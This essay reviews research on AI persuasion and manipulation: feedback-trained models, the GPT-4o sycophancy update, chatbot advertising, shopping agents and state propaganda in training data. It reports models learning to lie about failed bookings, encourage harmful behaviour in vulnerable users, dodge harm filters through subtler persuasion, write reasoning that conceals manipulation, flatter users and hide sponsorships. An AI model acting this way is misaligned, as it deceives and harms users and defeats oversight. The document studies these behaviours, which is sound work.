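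## Can manipulation appear when nobody rewards influence directly?

The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against its users' views because it was instructed to. A chatbot could also learn to manipulate people without such instructions, like the imagined assistant in the first section, which soothed Alice's worries about her diet to keep her satisfied. Companies often train real assistants on signs that people like them, such as thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers or continued use.

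Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table, but the booking system is down. If the assistant reports the failure, she may be annoyed and give it a thumbs-down. It would get a better rating by telling her that the table is booked, if she rates the reply before finding out that it isn't. It could also suggest that the restaurant isn't worth the trouble, so that she no longer wants the table. Training based only on her rating will reinforce whichever reply she rates highest.

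### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a language model would learn in this situation and three others. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

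The model learned different tactics in each setting:

- In *booking*, the tool always failed, and the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or to carry on as though nothing had gone wrong.
- In *therapy*, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and gave higher ratings to replies that supported them. The model told a chef who had stopped using heroin that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea.
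- In *advice*, users were undecided about something risky. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that protects the new organ.
- In *politics*, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had given almost none outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming because the model mostly exploited flaws in how people give ratings and did not need to make lasting changes to those people's values. The advice setting comes closest to the preference shifts described in the first section, since the model did better when it changed what the user decided to do.

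The researchers also let models write out private reasoning before they replied. Some of it looked like a strategy for manipulating the user, but most of it justified whatever replies training had favoured. Someone checking this reasoning for an intention to manipulate could easily miss the problem.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people who ask for help with a harmful habit probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model had notes about each user, like an assistant that remembers past conversations. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice.

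In one test, a chef called Mateo said he had been shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him his staff were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this:

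| | Rating from most users | Rating from the vulnerable 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good advice for everyone** | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| **Encouragement for everyone** | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| **Encouragement for the vulnerable only** | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Targeting vulnerable users raises the average rating by only 0.1 points, so a developer watching that average would hardly notice. But it raises the rating by 5 points in every conversation with a vulnerable user, so training would strongly favour it there. The 98% of users who disapprove of bad advice discourage it only in their own conversations.

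The model must be able to identify vulnerable users, and the notes made this easy because some explicitly described a user as tending to follow suggestions without question. In further tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also learn to identify them by subtle differences in their first messages or by how they replied, though it was slightly less accurate in some cases.

### Safeguards that made it subtler

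Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honest judgement). Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

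The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones it left in.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never connect this advice to a broken tool.

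### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Businesses and campaigns also want people to choose them over their rivals. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each message was based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Each model wrote competing versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people with different personalities who chose between them. The model then learned to write more like the version most of them preferred. One training method also taught it to predict the reasons they gave, and this method won more contests on average.

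The table shows the results of that method on new products, candidates and articles. Each trained model competed against its untrained version, so 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
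| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often in posts. They did all this even though their instructions told them to be truthful. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the article said at least 78.

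El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but from a low base. In a test with 1,024 articles, the number of misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's sales pitches are much weaker evidence because the rise is only about three pitches. On social media, Llama became more accurate.

The false claims can't explain most of the models' success. Llama won 55.9% of the sales contests, but fewer than 3% of its pitches were misleading. As with Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders, the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of training than the reason for their success. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't check them. Nobody received the product, so nobody could return it or leave a bad review, both of which can make dishonesty costly for a real seller.

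### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

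The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The company did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

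OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. Their approval was poor evidence that the update was safe, since the training had partly aimed to increase approval.

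Williams and colleagues' model singled out vulnerable users, but OpenAI did not report that its model did the same. Flattery still fits Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence when training selects it because people rate it highly. It also fits the trickery view if it leads someone to believe a bad plan is better than it is.

The commercial reasons for using this kind of feedback remained. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and GPT-4o had learned from their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices had hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on their choices for later updates, despite warnings from some staff. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that OpenAI's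 chief executive, Sam Altman, later called for "better use of user signals" as Google's AI was catching up.

Some users became very attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI was preparing to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. Some complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, was less warm, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage such attachment. Their complaints show that a company can lose users' approval by making a model more careful, but their attachment doesn't prove that GPT-4o manipulated them.

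### Do simulated users exaggerate the problem?

Like Williams and colleagues, El and Zou trained their models on simulated people, who may be easier to please than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people. Both dealt with the same AI agent on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave higher ratings, and the agent succeeded more often with them. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. The best model scored 76 out of 100 for how closely its simulated customers resembled people, while groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's audience, scored 72.1.

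Generous ratings alone would not have distorted Williams and colleagues' results, because they trained on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and adding two points to every rating would not have changed which ones those were. Simulated users' reluctance to complain matters more, because a real customer might ask for a confirmation number, which would make it riskier to lie about a booking. But we can learn little from customer-service tasks about how people react when a chatbot encourages them to drink.

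El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests that the gain in sales appeal was real, but it doesn't show whether training on real buyers' choices would also have taught the model to mislead.

Williams and colleagues accept that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That is reasonable, but they wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. Their experiments therefore show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are.

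### What real users reward

Meta has trained a model on feedback from real users, who can add a heart to replies from the company's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave hearts a small weight, users added 9.7% more of them than with the ordinary version. With three times that weight, users added 28% more, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

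People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model learned to exploit this by saying goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This is feedback gaming with real people, though it is more annoying than dangerous. Some other results are more worrying. The reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals and was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially open to influence.

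People also seem to trust models that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies increased users' trust in the models. But a friendly tone can win approval without misleading anyone. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues compared replies with equivalent content and found that people preferred those that engaged more openly with the other person's view. They warn that some tests for sycophancy may penalise this kind of courtesy.

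The most direct evidence on whether people approve of harmful replies comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

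Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, and often regretted it. Ratings therefore seem least useful as a warning when people don't realise anything is wrong. The comparison has limits, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who talk about personal problems may give more thumbs-up anyway.

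Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies, then used the preference model to pick the best reply to each prompt. The chosen replies were about as likely to be harmful as the rest, so the preference model didn't encourage the behaviour much or reliably discourage it. The danger may therefore depend on how much weight a company gives to users' raw ratings. OpenAI had increased that weight in its GPT-4o update.

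## What could advertisers do with agents trained to sway?

Advertising platforms hold huge records of which messages work, because they can see whether each person shown an ad clicks on it, whereas few people ever add a heart to a chatbot's reply. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used such records to train a language model that writes ads. The trained model's ads got slightly more clicks. Experiments have found much larger effects when an assistant makes the sales pitch during a conversation.

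### Training on clicks

When an advertiser on Facebook types in some text, Meta's tool suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The first models behind the tool had only learned to imitate sample ads. To improve on them, Jiang and colleagues collected old ads whose owners had tried several texts with the same picture, title and audience. They paired the texts and trained a reward model to give the one with more clicks per view a higher score. In the standard method they used, two texts with scores r₁ and r₂ are related by

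probability that the first text does better = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of doing better. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts with a high value of

r − β × (distance from a reference model) − α × length

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described in the second section, and it keeps the writing from drifting too far from the reference model's. The length penalty discourages the overly long ads that the model otherwise wrote. No term in the formula measures whether an ad is true or the product suits the person who clicks.

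For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or an imitation model. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click rate, up from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their ad text, and Meta's system favours the variations that perform best. Some of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from, even if each was no more persuasive.

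More clicks could come from manipulation or from clearer ads. Someone might click on a bookshop's ad because it mentions that the shop sells maps, or because it hints at a sale that doesn't exist. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a steady signal. Their main results don't cover purchases or the accuracy of the ads. El and Zou's simulated sales contests suggest that such training can slightly increase misleading claims, but testing this on Facebook would require comparing returns, complaints or buyers' regrets between the two groups. Advertisers had to approve each text, so they could have caught invented claims, but they had little reason to remove an exaggeration that worked.

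### When the pitch comes from an assistant

People generally know that a Facebook ad comes from a seller. But when they ask a chatbot for advice, it can choose which products to mention and how to describe them, so they may not see which parts of its answer are advertising.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much this matters in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. The detection score below is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

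| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so a prominent position had little effect, even in a chatbot. They chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot argued for them. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any bias, although those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting. Instructions to hide the persuasion made it harder to notice but also lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 20 percentage points, because the models used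 some of their tactics less.

The labels and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that labels identify a book as sponsored but don't make it clear that the chatbot's arguments are part of the promotion.

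Those arguments relied heavily on playing down the alternatives. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and often linked it to what the person had said. They gave the other books flat descriptions or added warnings about them. These two tactics were the most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book, but the models chose which tactics to use, so the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice. Outright false claims were rare, but this is still manipulation, because a reader who assumes that an assistant describes every book with equal care will draw the wrong conclusion from true descriptions.

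Whether the readers lost much is less clear. They could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so the choice can't have mattered much to them.

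### When the user's interest costs the company money

*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in scenarios with higher stakes. A model acting as a booking assistant could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Its instructions encouraged it to favour sponsors but left the decision to the model. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

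In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But some models recommended sponsors likely to harm the user. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of trials.

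To find out what drove the recommendations, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ the weight it gives to the company's gain. Almost all the models leaned strongly towards the sponsor, but they responded more consistently to the user's loss than to the size of the commission. They seem to have followed a hint from the company without trying hard to maximize its earnings.

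This matters because neither experiment trained a model to sell. A company that used commission as a training reward would directly reward a higher γ, and the model could learn by trial and error which users accept an expensive recommendation. Instructions might not reverse the effects of that training. Many of the models Wu and colleagues tested became more helpful when told to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight even more.

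Users may have a simple defence against models that promote products only because they are instructed to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work and found a similar leaning towards sponsors. It also reports that a short request for a comparison table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table makes it harder for the model to leave out the cheaper price, but users must first suspect that they need one.

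### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's rules keep ads from playing the persuasive role that Salvi and colleagues tested. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads are labeled and usually appear below the answer. They run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot change what it writes or read users' conversations. OpenAI also keeps ads out of discussions of health and politics. This arrangement is closest to the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which had little effect on choices. Some advertising agencies complained in August that they weren't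 seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

Ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers can still use the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how a language model reads the chat and nominates ads. OpenAI also considers advertisers' bids and "expected relevance and outcomes", and if users allow personalisation, the system can draw on their past chats. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that her car has broken down and she has a job interview on Thursday. An ad for car loans could reach her when she is least able to shop around, even if its wording is the same for everyone. The same targeting could also show her an ad for a cheap local mechanic, which she might welcome.

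Users can also message an advertiser through an ad. If the advertiser's own AI agent replies, the user is again talking to a persuasive chatbot, although she at least knows whom it works for.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the ads had no effect on the company's measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, 65% of whom called ads in chatbot responses unacceptable. People may mind ads less when they are separate from the answer, or they may have got used to the idea.

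### Selling to a shopping agent

Some buyers no longer see sales pitches because AI agents shop for them. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web and make purchases through accounts that a user connects. A seller who wants to reach these buyers has to influence their agents.

A seller can test thousands of product descriptions on the same model that shoppers use, if the model is public, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues had to practise on an imitation of their targets. A description that succeeds in these tests may also work on every agent built on that model, at least until its developer updates it.

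*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments on how to sway these agents. Agents were more likely to choose a product or tool if it was higher in a list or had promotional wording. Manipulative words in a tool's name or description had the same effect. A "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, but this effect was weaker when they were told in their instructions that they worked for a booking platform. Agents may take more notice of labels than Salvi and colleagues' readers did, which gives sellers a reason to leave the labels off.

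Advertisers already place ads in the tools that agents use. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, to give agents tools such as product search. They found evidence of ads on only 579 of 101,363 open servers. But just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid where they led. Many were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission and may not change which products the agent sees. The ads did vary with the agent's request, and adding an intention to buy or narrowing the question changed them about as much as changing the subject. A user sees an ad's label only if her agent passes it on.

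Persuasion might also affect an agent in ways that are harder to trace. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had agents read arguments on subjects such as climate engineering before doing unrelated web research. The agents then took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16% more sites. That alone wouldn't help a seller much, and the models were small, with unstable opinions. The main one changed its stated opinion and kept the new one in 52% of trials with no persuasive message, compared with 63% to 69% with one.

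A good shopping agent could also protect its user, because it can compare hundreds of offers without tiring or being rushed. Whether it protects the user depends partly on who pays for it, since a company that earns commission on purchases has the same conflict of interest as the booking company Wu and colleagues describe.

### Better matches and concentrated power

Users want a suitable product at a good price, advertisers want a sale, and platforms want advertising revenue and users who keep coming back. All three can gain when someone learns from an ad about a product she needs. OpenAI says its ads help people discover options they might not have found otherwise. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, accept that targeting has this "benign face", and that people would be lost online without some way to find relevant products.

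The trouble is that the advertiser's measure of success doesn't identify good matches. Benn and Lazar describe how targeting separates "persuadables" from people who would buy anyway, people who never will, and people whom an ad would put off. An ad's effect on someone is

effect = chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it

Suppose an ad raises the chance of a purchase from 10% to 30% for two people. One had never heard of a product that solves her problem, and the other finds it hard to say no. The gain is 20 points for both, so an agent trained on sales would seek them out equally. The benefit of matching people with products also can't justify recommending a flight at twice the price when the cheaper one is just as good. It can't explain why 61% of Salvi and colleagues' readers chose books that the researchers had picked at random to be sponsored, either. Some of the harm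 in that experiment would have fallen on the writers whose books the chatbot had played down.

Benn and Lazar think that looking for harm in each message misses much of what is wrong with automated influence, which they define as the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to shape their behaviour. An *interactional* critique concerns whether this influence wrongs a particular person, while a *structural* critique concerns how it distributes power, knowledge and resources across society, and what its many small effects add up to.

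Benn and Lazar start with privacy. Suppose a company learns from millions of users that certain music and browsing habits tend to go with a particular sexuality, then uses this to guess the sexuality of a woman who has never revealed it. Benn and Lazar doubt that she has a right to sole control over her listening records, because the music service helped to create them. The guess also depends on other people's data, which she can't claim to control. Her individual rights therefore can't easily support the whole objection, but the company still knows a great deal about a whole population. They argue that the objections about exploitation and manipulation are also stronger in structural form, and that the underlying problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

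In Meta's test, the trained model produced roughly two extra clicks per thousand views, which is trivial for any one viewer but adds up to roughly two million clicks per billion views. The benefits of good matching grow with scale in the same way, so the net effect could still be positive. A structural critic can accept this and still object that a few companies decide what more than a billion people are shown, and that those people never agreed to give them that power.

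The strength of this objection depends partly on how easily people can leave. A ChatGPT user who dislikes ads can pay for a higher plan or accept lower limits on the free one. A small business has less choice if its customers shop through an assistant where its rivals pay to appear. Benn and Lazar don't think anyone has an individual right to a particular distribution of power, so they leave the remedy to collective political decision.

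## What could autocrats and political campaigns do with such agents?

Benn and Lazar want people to decide through politics how much a few companies should be able to influence them. But politicians want to influence people too. A government that could use AI to change what citizens believe would be less likely to lose power through elections or protests.

Persuasive AI tools clearly exist, and governments and campaigns have used some fairly simple ones. There is much less evidence that their use has changed many people's opinions.

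### From broadcasts to personal influence

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is an early statement of the danger. It starts from the fact that ordinary propaganda is limited by how expensive personal attention is. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than posters or broadcasts do, but no government could afford to give every citizen a well-informed human friend who supported the ruling party. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could talk to every citizen daily at little cost.

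Whoever controlled an AI companion would choose which opinions it promoted, and the AI would not need superhuman powers to influence its users. Barnes imagines a companion that half of its users grow attached to over some months, and that then affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

A state could afford to train such a system. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations and then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their 2025 reward model. Barnes guesses that governments and others spend tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda, though she found no reliable estimate.

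These systems also put control in fewer hands. Barnes cites an estimate that Chinese party workers have written about 500 million social media posts, but workers can refuse, leak their orders or do the job badly. A chatbot's owner can change what it tells millions of people by editing one set of instructions. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI, its developer, acknowledged that a change to its software had steered it towards a political topic. The episode shows that an owner can easily redirect a chatbot, though people quickly notice a clumsy attempt.

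An autocrat can combine such agents with surveillance and censorship. A state that reads its citizens' chats can track their opinions and use any change in them as a training reward, whereas someone who puts up a poster rarely learns whom it convinced. In Barnes's most pessimistic scenario, schools use AI tutors designed to instil an ideology. Researchers compare the tutors' tactics over several years, partly by using pupils' conversations to predict who will criticise the party or join a protest. Censorship then removes the arguments that might have changed the pupils' minds back.

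Barnes mainly feared that beliefs would pass from one generation to the next much more reliably. Today many children reject their parents' ideology, and false ideas sometimes fail because they are false. If persuasion became strong enough to prevent this, an authoritarian government could last much longer. But Barnes thought this threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems seeking power for themselves. She estimated a 30% chance that companions as persuasive as the one she imagined would arrive well before AI that could make long-term plans, and called her figures "very made-up".

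### Why a ruler might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show why a ruler who can persuade people cheaply might find an evenly split public more useful than one that agrees.

In the model, an elite must choose between two policies, such as tariffs and free trade. Its preference depends on each year's circumstances, and it needs the support of at least half the public to enact either policy. It can pay to change people's opinions, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. Opinions persist, so the support it builds for tariffs this year becomes an obstacle if it wants free trade next year.

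Suppose the elite gains 1 each year it gets its way, and moving a share x of the public costs it 10x². The elite wants tariffs this year, and 70% of people already support them. There is a 50% chance it will want free trade next year. If it does nothing now, it may then have to move 20% of the public, at a cost of 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. The expected cost is half that, or 0.2.

The elite can do better by lowering support for tariffs to about 63% this year:

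10 × 0.067² + ½ × 10 × 0.133² ≈ 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13

It spends money to weaken support for a policy it currently wants, while keeping its majority, so that changing direction will be cheaper if it later changes its mind.

The result changes if a rival with opposite aims will take power next year. A narrow majority for tariffs would then be easy for the rival to overturn. The elite instead tries to push support just beyond the point where overturning it would cost the rival more than 1. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". These are the elite's best choices over two years:

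| Cost of moving a share x | Support for tariffs now | Best level with no rival | Best level if a rival takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x² | 70% | 63% | 82% |
| 10x² | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5x² | 90% | 77% | 95% |

In the last two rows, an elite with no rival leaves a 90% majority alone when persuasion is at the higher price, because breaking it down would cost too much, but starts to divide the public at half that price. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

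When the elite has a rival, cheaper persuasion can at first lead it to seek a larger majority. But if the cost falls below 4x², the rival can overturn even unanimous support for less than 1, so no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, which span many years, both elites then push the public towards an even split.

Polarisation in this model means only that the public is evenly divided. The two halves need not hate each other or hold extreme views. The model also assumes that persuasion works and that only those in power can use it. It includes no independent press, and its elite can't ignore the majority, although many autocrats do. Kunievsky therefore explains why a ruler might use persuasive AI in a surprising way, but gives no evidence that any ruler has done so.

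### What states have done so far

Before language models, online influence operations depended on human workers. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter to influence Americans. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The operation may still have spread some distrust, which was another of its aims.

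Schroeder and colleagues worry that AI will remove the limits on what such operations can do. They describe a malicious "swarm" of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's responses across several platforms with little human supervision. Older bots often posted identical messages, which made them easy to spot. Agents in a swarm could each write in a different style, join a community and argue for the same policy for months.

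A few hundred agents posing as neighbours could make a fringe view look popular. This could persuade people without any good argument, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to share it. It would be manipulation that exploits their reasoning, since agreement among many people is useful evidence only if they made up their minds independently. The agents could also use reinforcement learning to test thousands of messages an hour and keep those that got the intended response. Others could harass a journalist or politician until she withdrew from public life.

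Most of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. They report that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. That is evidence that deepfakes were used, but not that anyone ran a working swarm or changed votes. Barnes reports that China's Central Propaganda Department had published plans to use AI for "thought management", although a study of 2016 data found no sign that the Chinese state was automating its propaganda.

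Some operations seem to target AI systems instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are hard to use and get few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models. A model trained on those articles may repeat their claims to people who would never visit the sites.

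*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers much stronger evidence that state media can affect models' output. The researchers compared newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and material from an official news app with a public collection of Chinese text used for training models. They found 3.1 million documents in the collection that shared long passages with this state material. That was 1.64% of the collection, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had evidently copied much of the text.

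Waight and colleagues tested whether such text could change a model's answers by giving a small open model extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model called China an autocratic country. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy, while a version trained on the same amount of general web text still called it autocratic.

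The researchers could not retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges who didn't know which answer was which found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers then studied 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

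Text in a country's language may be more favorable to its government for reasons other than state control, and AI companies don't disclose what they train on. The combined evidence is still good reason to think that state media affects models' answers. Most of the main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues repeated several of them on newer models and got the same results.

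Waight and colleagues believe that governments' influence on the models has so far been unintentional, since the governments were trying to influence their own citizens. This influence also didn't require rewarding the models for influencing people. A model trained only to predict text can pass on a government's message, and a reader can't tell that a sentence in its answer began as an official script. But the study measured the models' answers, not whether those answers changed anyone's opinion.

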